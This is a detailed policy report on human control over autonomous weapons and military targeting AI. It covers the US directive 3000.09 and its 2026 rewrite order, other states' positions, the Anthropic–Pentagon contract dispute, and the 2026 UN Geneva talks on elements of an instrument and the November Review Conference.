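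The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. It therefore excludes landmines, which are autonomous weapons by the Red Cross's definition. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon system, so targeting software such as Maven seems to fall outside it unless the software is part of a weapon.

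### Which weapons need senior approval

In the United States, most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing has been realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the software, the mission, the surroundings or the set of targets can require a new review.

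Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised defences that attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, to protect bases, vehicles or ships with people in or on them;
- similar defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels, an exemption added in 2023;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

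A weapon's classification therefore depends largely on whether a person has selected the target. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, which is too general. This is why the drone swarm from the first section is hard to classify once the tanks have scattered. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can also count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in its sensor's view.

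The loitering munition that searches 100 square kilometres for enemy radars would need this review. It is autonomous because "any radar that matches the profile" is a class of targets, and no exemption applies because it attacks rather than defends. The officials would ask whether it keeps to the hour and search area set by the commander, and how its design and planned use account for the villages. They could then approve it. The version that also targets people would go to the same officials, and the directive does not prohibit either version.

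The inability to recall the munition might cause more difficulty. The directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, but does not specify that these must work after launch. If the munition uses AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also apply, and they call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

Some safeguards changed between the 2012 and 2023 versions. In 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be unable to choose new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. The matching paragraph in the 2023 version has no such rule, although a weapon intended to act autonomously in that situation would now need senior review. Both versions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the requirement for a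 legal review from this waiver, but the 2023 version drops that exception. A separate duty to review the legality of weapons remains outside the part that can be waived, so on a plain reading, a waiver removes the senior officials' check that the legal review has taken place, but not the legal review itself.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems. Horowitz said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements for all of them. His description suggests that critics and officials are arguing about different things, since campaigners want a limit on which weapons may exist, while the Pentagon has written a procedure for approving them.

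The Pentagon's directive is also policy rather than law, so the executive branch can change the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Congress has passed legislation requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a further duty to notify Congress of waivers.

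### Judgement instead of control

In a white paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018, American officials explained why they have avoided the word "control". They argued that a person may control every function of a weapon and still approve its proposals by reflex, with hardly any judgement. An automatic function may also carry out a commander's intentions more reliably than manual control would. They explained that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon.

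The first half of this argument agrees with the critics, since a person who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up would fail both an American test of judgment and Article 36's test of control. But an officer who approves a mission or an official who approves a design can exercise "judgment" well before an attack, while "control" suggests that someone can still affect what happens. The American wording therefore fits weapons that choose their own targets after launch much more easily than "control" does.

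The word "appropriate" also makes the promise hard to check, because the directive sets no minimum level of judgement that applies to every weapon. An outsider who knew exactly how an attack had happened might still be unable to say whether it broke the policy. The requirements on time, area and testing are easier to check.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. It orders the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

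The memorandum contains little about human judgement. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This ability could be useful in an attack, but an operator could have it without ever considering a target. The memorandum mentions human oversight only in a complaint about foreign competitors who disregard it. It states that commanders and agency heads remain accountable, but in a passage about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties rather than attacks.

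The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. A framework published alongside the Biden memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The June memorandum contains no similar restriction, though the replacement guidance may.

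Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected within a week in a letter to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the update sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. A critic quoted in Small Wars Journal complained more broadly that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

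In late July, seven weeks after the order, Just Security described the update as still pending. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, so nobody outside government can say how the wording on judgement will change. Part of the update may stay secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

Members of Congress have also tried to write rules. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a defence bill with draft requirements for human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's draft would go further in one respect, by telling the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that lawmakers proposed this because they worry about software that generates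 target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said it would be a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, makes a similar proposal, arguing that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

That would close the gap left by the exclusion of non-weapons, but three senior officials could hardly review every update to targeting software, which ranges from a map that displays a probable rocket launcher to a program that plans the night's attacks. A workable rule would have to specify which functions need review.

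### Positions in seven other countries

The other governments have published much less. The table lists their main statements alongside the American directive. Most come from papers written for the Geneva talks. In these papers, governments describe the rules they would like every country to follow, but the papers do not bind their own armed forces.

| State | What it promises or proposes | Systems covered | Status |
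|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023) | Designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Internal policy; senior review can be waived |
| Britain (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Government policy |
| China (2022) | A ban on "unacceptable" weapons and human control over the rest | Autonomous weapons, in two categories | Proposal for international rules |
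| Russia (2022) | Human control by methods that each state chooses | Fully autonomous uncrewed systems, except munitions | Diplomatic position; no new treaty |
| Israel (from 2014) | Human judgement during development and use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Diplomatic position; no new treaty |
| India (2019, 2023) | Human responsibility for decisions to use weapons | Weapon systems | Agreed principle; a treaty is premature |
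| France and Germany (2022) | A ban on weapons completely outside human control and limits on others | Lethal autonomous weapons | Joint proposal for international rules |

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a Ministry of Defence policy paper of June 2022, sets out Britain's position that there "must" be human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean either supervision in real time or limits set beforehand, so a commander who sends out a munition for an hour could satisfy the requirement. A ministry directive of November 2024, JSP 936, covers the ministry's use of AI more generally, including software that supports decisions, and staff must follow it.

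Russia's papers define lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator. This definition is narrow in an unusual way, because it may exclude loitering munitions, which are arguably ordnance. Russia accepts that people should be able to intervene, but it leaves the form of control to each state and holds that existing law is enough. It would therefore be hard for another government to accuse Russia of breaking its commitments.

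Israel's language is close to the American wording. Its diplomats have said at the Geneva talks that it is safe to assume human judgement will be part of developing, testing, approving and using such weapons. This reads more like a forecast than a commitment. In 2019 India and the other members of the CCW accepted that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. India has since opposed negotiating a treaty at this stage, and in 2023 it voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024 its defence ministry published a framework for assessing whether military AI is trustworthy, which covers qualities such as reliability and transparency.

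In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed a two-part approach. They would ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the others so that people keep sufficient control. France's defence ethics committee had made the same distinction in 2021, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. Few armed forces would want a weapon that no commander directs, so the important commitments from France and Germany are in the second part of the proposal, which would cover most autonomous weapons and still needs detailed rules.

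### China's narrow category

China's proposal is easy to misread as support for a broad ban. Its working paper of July 2022 describes unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics:

1. They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while they carry out their task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
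5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a weapon that lacks any one of them escapes the proposed ban. A manufacturer could add an off switch, or lock the software before launch so that it no longer learns. The fourth characteristic, that the weapon kills regardless of its target, narrows the ban further to weapons that already break the rule of distinction, so the ban would add almost nothing to existing law.

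The radar-hunting munition fits neither of the paper's two categories. It is lethal, acts alone and cannot be recalled, but it is not "unacceptable" because it attacks only radars and does not learn. It is not "acceptable" either, because China requires that weapons in that category be under human control at all times and that people be able to suspend them at any moment. Many of the hard cases also fall between the two categories.

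The paper can be read more generously, because its list of characteristics is "not limited to" these five and it does not explicitly say that all of them must be present. It also requires that people be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time, which is stricter than anything in the American directive. If China applied this requirement to every weapon outside the banned category, it would be giving up munitions that cannot be recalled. But the paper asks for future international rules and does not announce limits on the Chinese armed forces. China also said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would still allow their development.

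### Declarations on military AI

A few international texts cover military AI in general, including targeting decision-support systems, but none is legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China, Russia and India have not. The State Department's explanation expressly includes decision-support systems. One of the declaration's measures calls for states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing because it gave none, despite other evidence.

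Most of the commitments are worded as things states "should" do, and each government decides for itself whether it has done enough. The first version included a call for states to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted it.

The United States had announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. That summit, in The Hague, ended with a general call to action, which both the United States and China supported. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty states, but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action. It lists decision-support systems in combat among the uses that need attention, and calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control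 over the use of force. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

The United Nations has also taken up military AI beyond weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on it. Discussions followed in 2026, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats them as a new forum for agreeing on norms, separate from the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons. Because the forum has a wider membership and subject, it could cover targeting software, but governments that have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons may find it no easier to agree on a larger topic.

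Directive 3000.09 is binding within the Pentagon but covers only weapons, and these texts, which do cover targeting software, are not binding. Britain's internal rules are an exception. The gap matters more as software takes over earlier steps in the targeting cycle. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. An approval step can satisfy every policy described here and still leave people too little time to intervene.

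### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, disagreed over whether the existing rules were enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allowed military use of its technology except for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 9 January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its two limits, according to the Arms Control Association.

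On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defense contractors and suppliers from working with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes these steps. The dispute went to court.

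Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than the outcome of their dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons without human involvement, but he did not rule the weapons out permanently. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed over who should set the limit and whether it should be in the contract.

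Agreeing to "any lawful use" is a real concession, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons once the right officials have approved them. A supplier that relies on the directive alone accepts those weapons and any future change to the directive, such as the one Trump ordered three months after the dispute.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that bars the Pentagon from using the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The account also cites the 2023 version of the directive. The limit is contractual, but much of its content comes from law and policy outside the contract. The directive calls for human judgement but does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may exclude fewer weapons than its wording suggests.

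The government also argued that an army that has built its planning around a model cannot have the supplier withdraw it during a war, and that voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country fights. The June memorandum turned this position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many see the rule on contracts as a response to Anthropic. They add that the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

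Both sides raise valid but different concerns. A company's terms of use are a poor substitute for public rules, since the company can change them or a competitor can offer terms the buyer prefers. But the public rules here were a policy that the buyer had written and could rewrite alone. The dispute shows that one major supplier thought the policy insufficient, but not that the Pentagon was planning to put Claude in charge of a weapon.

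### What outsiders can check

Official texts are the best evidence of what a government has told its staff to do, who has to sign and what exceptions it has kept, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens in an operation. The public does not know how often the main American safeguard, a senior review of weapons, has been used. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not comment on whether particular weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

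An absence of known reviews could mean that the Pentagon was cautious and proposed no weapon that needed one, that officials classified weapons as semi-autonomous, or that the reviews were secret. These explanations have very different implications for human control, and the directive's text is compatible with all of them. The reports that Congress now requires should help its members distinguish between them, but the public will benefit only if Congress or the Pentagon releases the reports.

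Even a complete list of approved weapons would not show how targeting is done from day to day. The Pentagon has not published the revised targeting manual that Amoussou described, and Directive 3000.09 does not set a minimum time for considering a target or a maximum number of targets per officer. An officer who approves eighty proposals in an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each, and the directive does not establish whether that allows an appropriate level of judgement.

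## What the United Nations drafts say about human control

Governments have tried to agree on a shared minimum in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report containing "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements are not binding, but the United States, Russia, China and the states that want a treaty all accepted the same text, which they have not done for any summit declaration on military AI. The earlier drafts show which parts of human control they disagreed on.

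### From principles to clauses

The group first agreed on eleven short guiding principles, which the members of the CCW endorsed in 2019. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* outlines them. Under these principles, people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not specify how a person should exercise control or how much control is enough. The group's 2023 report was more concrete and listed limits that states could place on a weapon's targets, how long it operates and the area it covers.

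Later in 2023 the members asked the group for elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed states that want a treaty and states that oppose one to work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, combined the proposals into a "rolling text" and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that held this view, 66 of them members of the CCW.

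### The rolling text of December 2025

The version dated 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the usual abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems. It begins with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Its main sentence on the human role is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" if the use and effects of these weapons are to comply with international law. States "should" ensure this by five kinds of measure:

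- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations, especially for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and gives "due regard for ethical considerations";
- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning in the field;
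- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

The text also contains prohibitions, which use a stronger verb than the recommendations. States may not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or weapons whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. These bans mostly repeat existing law, so most of what would be new to a commander is in the recommendations.

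The radar-hunting munition from the earlier sections would satisfy most of the five measures. The commander has restricted it to radars, one hour and 100 square kilometres, and has considered the law before launch. Nobody can recall it, but the words "and/or" mean that self-destruction at the end of the hour is enough. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit is harder to satisfy, because someone may park a lorry carrying a radar beside a village clinic after the launch, and the text does not specify how likely that has to be before the commander must not launch.

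In a January statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the draft did not clearly ban systems that lack human control. It wanted an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control, and thought the choice between "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" mattered less. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) covers an online consultation with observers that month and reports that others noticed the draft did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable".

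### What changed by September

The chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September, the day before the talks were due to end, according to the document list of UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office. The table compares the two drafts on four matters. The July entries are based on ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which goes through the draft's main paragraphs, and the September entries are based on what the chair and the delegates said at the talks.

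| Matter | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Last week of talks and adoption, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of targets | A person should assess the legal obligations; no duty to approve each target | Human judgement and control required, with four specific measures | Draft of 3 September: "as feasible" added, and "human" removed from before "control". Adopted: control and human judgement required so that use complies with the law |
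| Predictability and reliability | Neither word; effects that people can adequately anticipate and control | Targeting functions adequately predictable and reliable; also traceable and explainable | Draft of 3 September: "explainable" removed, the other three kept. Adopted, in the chair's summary: people can understand the use and expected effects |
| Limits on target type, area and duration | All three, plus the number of engagements; military objects only | Restriction to military objectives by nature removed; no ban on targeting people | Chair on 3 September: a measure close to the 2023 report, apparently the one on these limits. Adopted: a clause on mission parameters, which Türkiye read as allowing autonomous functions within them |
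| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Not among the clauses that the ICRC called essential | The chair's summary of the adopted elements mentions law but not ethics |

The best record of the adopted requirement is the chair's presentation to a preparatory meeting a week later, which appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, a specification of how people exercise them, and measures to support this. He did not mention approval of each target, predictability or ethics, but a summary can leave things out, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the clauses were removed. The evidence is weakest for ethics, because the December text also had a separate paragraph on the principles of humanity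 and the dictates of public conscience.

In the December phrase, "human" applies to both "judgement" and "control", but the reordered "control and human judgement" could be read to allow control by a machine. An academic observer from Nottingham University asked for "human" to be restored in two places. Stop Killer Robots was less worried, because it thought the draft still recognised that people are the ones who exercise control.

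The campaign was more concerned about "as feasible", and so was Sri Lanka. Its delegate argued that the phrase would turn a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference". Commanders could then say that human judgement was not feasible in a fast, intense battle, when they would be most tempted to rely on the machine. However, the existing rule of precautions also requires attackers to do only what is feasible. Whether the phrase weakens the law depends on what it qualifies. Delegates discussed the paragraph containing it in a closed informal session the same evening.

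### Who asked for the cuts

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an October article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, reported that wording on human control and on protection had dropped out of the text after three years of talks. The transcripts partly support this. Speech-recognition software produced them, and the United Nations does not treat them as official records, but they show who objected to what.

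The December text had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations, which he did not name, rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might water down existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sri Lanka expressed regret or concern. Germany stated for the record that it still considers the matter an integral part of future negotiations.

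That afternoon the delegates went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States said it would prefer to delete the clause on reliability, predictability and traceability, though it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported the deletion and objected especially to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word would set. The United States also could not accept a clause on reviewing modifications to existing weapons, and had "significant editorial suggestions" for two of the three prohibitions. Russia wanted to delete the clause on modifications too, as well as a paragraph on taking the rules into account when designing a weapon. It wanted two other paragraphs to say that states "are encouraged to" act.

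Russia also asked the group to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", and called this a matter of style. Norway agreed that the meaning was much the same, but it joined Switzerland, Austria, Cuba, Panama and Peru in defending the original because all six want a future treaty to have two tiers, with bans on some weapons and rules for the rest. Russia's wording seems to have gone into the draft, since the next day Türkiye's delegate listed that paragraph among those worded with "must".

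Russia and the United States disagreed over a phrase under which humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". Russia asked for it to be put back, and the United States objected because some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on technology. Russia also wanted to add a passage, agreed by the group in 2019, on risks that include losing control of the system.

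The most substantial argument was about predictability. Türkiye's delegate said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, or for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that people cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. It added that accountability is hard to ensure if nobody can trace what happened. Switzerland asked how a commander could estimate collateral damage without predicting the weapon's effects. Türkiye's objection justifies a word like "adequately", which was already in the July draft, but it is a much weaker reason for deleting the clause.

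The paragraph on legal reviews moved from number 38 to 37 before the adoption, so at least one more paragraph had been cut or merged with another. The chair proposed to "stop the clock" on Friday and reconvene in another room at 7:30 p.m. The report is dated Friday, but The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) places the agreement on Saturday. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the result did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

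### The 2026 definition

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable" of finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

According to the United Nations transcript, hours before the adoption the chair recorded the group's understanding that this paragraph depends on what a system can do, rather than on its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered and rejected wording based on those two criteria. Read together with a sub-paragraph on effects, the definition also covers any use of a system that has this capability, so it could cover the radar-hunting munition even when its user only means to destroy equipment.

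The chair also made a distinction that applies to the swarm sent against a tank formation. If the people who plan or carry out the attack have identified a particular formation themselves, they have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they give the system only a class of targets and it works out which objects to attack, the system falls within the definition. The American directive makes a similar distinction. The chair's explanation does not cover what happens once the tanks have scattered.

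Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, calls the definition a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). His first doubt concerns the words "combination" and "operating together". Until June the drafts had required components to be "functionally integrated". Under that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said that the new words mean the same and avoid a term that delegations might interpret in different ways. Sari disagrees, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and any of several launchers may attack it. The components that make up "the weapon" can change from one attack to the next, and it may not be possible to say in advance which they will be.

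Sari also questions the word "capable", which, taken literally, could cover a sensor or a piece of software merely because it might contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether the governments intended it.

A treaty could solve some of these problems of scope by listing examples. The chair's explanations help, but they are one person's account of what the group understood, and a government could dispute them once negotiations begin.

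### Software whose targets a person approves

Much targeting software probably falls outside paragraph 25. If a program marks a vehicle as a probable rocket launcher, an officer accepts the proposal and an artillery crew fires, the officer and crew have intervened. The arrangement therefore does not identify, select and engage a target by itself, and the program alone contains no weapon. The report's clauses on control would then not apply, whether the officer studied the images for twenty minutes or clicked after ten seconds, because "intervention", like "in the loop", does not specify how carefully a person must review a target.

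The emphasis on capability means that some of these systems still count as autonomous weapons. If the same network could send the vehicle's position straight to a loitering munition, which then attacked by itself, the system would be capable of attacking without the officer. On the chair's reading, it would be an autonomous weapon even in a unit that always asks an officer first. The Altius drones described earlier might count for the same reason, even if an operator decides on every attack.

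An army that wants to keep its system outside the definition could build in an approval step that the software cannot skip. The definition does not distinguish between a step where officers have time and evidence, which may be a real safeguard, and one where they only press a button.

The December text also leaves a gap for weapons it clearly covers. In a separate working paper, Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and singling out the actual person or object. He concludes that nobody can fulfil the whole duty when activating the weapon, because the duty concerns the object the weapon will actually strike. If he is right, the December text's assessment by a person before launch covers only part of what existing law demands, and someone or something has to complete the check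 later. A machine can gather the information and single out a vehicle, but if only people bear legal duties, as the ICRC holds, it is hard to see how a machine could also decide what the target is in law.

### The case for a treaty and a ban on targeting people

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a strong basis for negotiating a binding instrument, but it wanted two additions that it considers necessary for the text to do more than restate the law. The more far-reaching one would ban autonomous weapons that a person triggers by being present, coming close or touching something, and weapons whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The ban would not cover the munition that attacks radars, even though the radar's crew may die, because the munition responds to a signal rather than to the crew.

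The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon could attack people autonomously without a serious risk of breaking the law, for example by hitting soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that such weapons might spread to criminals or terrorists, and to the police, who may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Human Rights Watch also cites algorithmic bias and the loss of dignity when a machine selects a person to die.

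The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but if it goes back to carrying commuters before the weapon arrives, the weapon's sensors still detect a bus. A tank stays military whatever it is doing. The December text only recommended a looser version of this limit, using the phrase "military objects", which, read literally, would also have excluded people as targets.

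Both additions address the problem of discernment by ruling out the targets that sensors are worst at judging. They are easier to check than a general requirement of judgement, because an inspector could examine a target profile and see whether it includes people, but would find it much harder to establish what a commander understood at a particular time. Their weakness is that they forbid a whole class of weapons because of errors that better sensors might one day avoid, and states that expect such sensors will not want to give the weapons up.

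Austria wants a treaty for a more political reason. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation, which would undermine the law they all say they accept. The varied national policies described above suggest that this has already begun.

### The case for existing law

Russia told the same meeting that its position had not changed, and that each state should choose its own forms of control. It sees no convincing argument for additional "preventive" bans or restrictions, and expects the weapons to bring large advantages, including in complying with the law. The United States also opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient.

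In the September talks, the American delegation accepted most of the proposed measures on testing, training and bias, but wanted the text to make clear that they serve compliance with humanitarian law. Otherwise, it argued, a government might test its weapon, use it lawfully and still be accused of failing to meet a separate standard of understanding. Switzerland was willing to consider a closer link between the measures and compliance, but pointed out that these clauses only say what states "should" do and that the measures may also be useful for other purposes.

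The preference for existing law is easiest to defend where a new term has no agreed meaning, as with "traceable", but it is less convincing for the clause about modifications. If new software changes which objects a weapon attacks, the review of the old version can hardly establish that the new one is lawful, so a duty to review the weapon again seems to follow from the existing duty to review. The American objection may have been to the wording, since Brazil recalled that the United States had earlier suggested other language for the same clause. Russia called the clause redundant, but redundancy is a weak reason to reject it, as Pakistan said about another paragraph.

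### Türkiye's reservation

Türkiye joined the consensus but first stated how it understood the text. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye understood the word "must" to reflect only obligations that a state already has. It is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains the duty to review new weapons, and it did not want to take on that duty indirectly. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

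Türkiye's statement binds no other government, but its narrow point about control is well supported. Even the organisation Article 36 does not ask for constant direct control, and both the December wording and the chair's summary make human control a means of complying with international law. A government that believes its weapon can comply with little human involvement may conclude from that wording that little is needed. States that want more can reply that, in practice, no weapon of this kind can comply unless people set limits on it. The text cannot settle whether they are right, because that depends on the weapons and their commanders.

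This also helps explain how 128 countries could agree. Governments that consider existing law sufficient could accept a control requirement that they believe adds nothing to it. The others could accept it as a first step, and many explicitly did. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" that hardly reflected Norway's ambitions, while Chile called it a starting point and insisted that later talks must not erode it.

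### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the CCW's members endorse the elements at the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November, and decide there by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted the members to authorise negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the questions still open after the last week. Russia wanted to renew the group of experts and keep it as a forum for discussion.

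Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

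The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the members gave the experts two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, blames Russia for the failure to agree on treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

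This is less than most governments wanted, but the new mandate moves the work from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. The experts can build on the September wording, but they will also have to return to what they dropped or postponed, such as the ban on making unlawful weapons. The new text could still become a political declaration like the ones on military AI.

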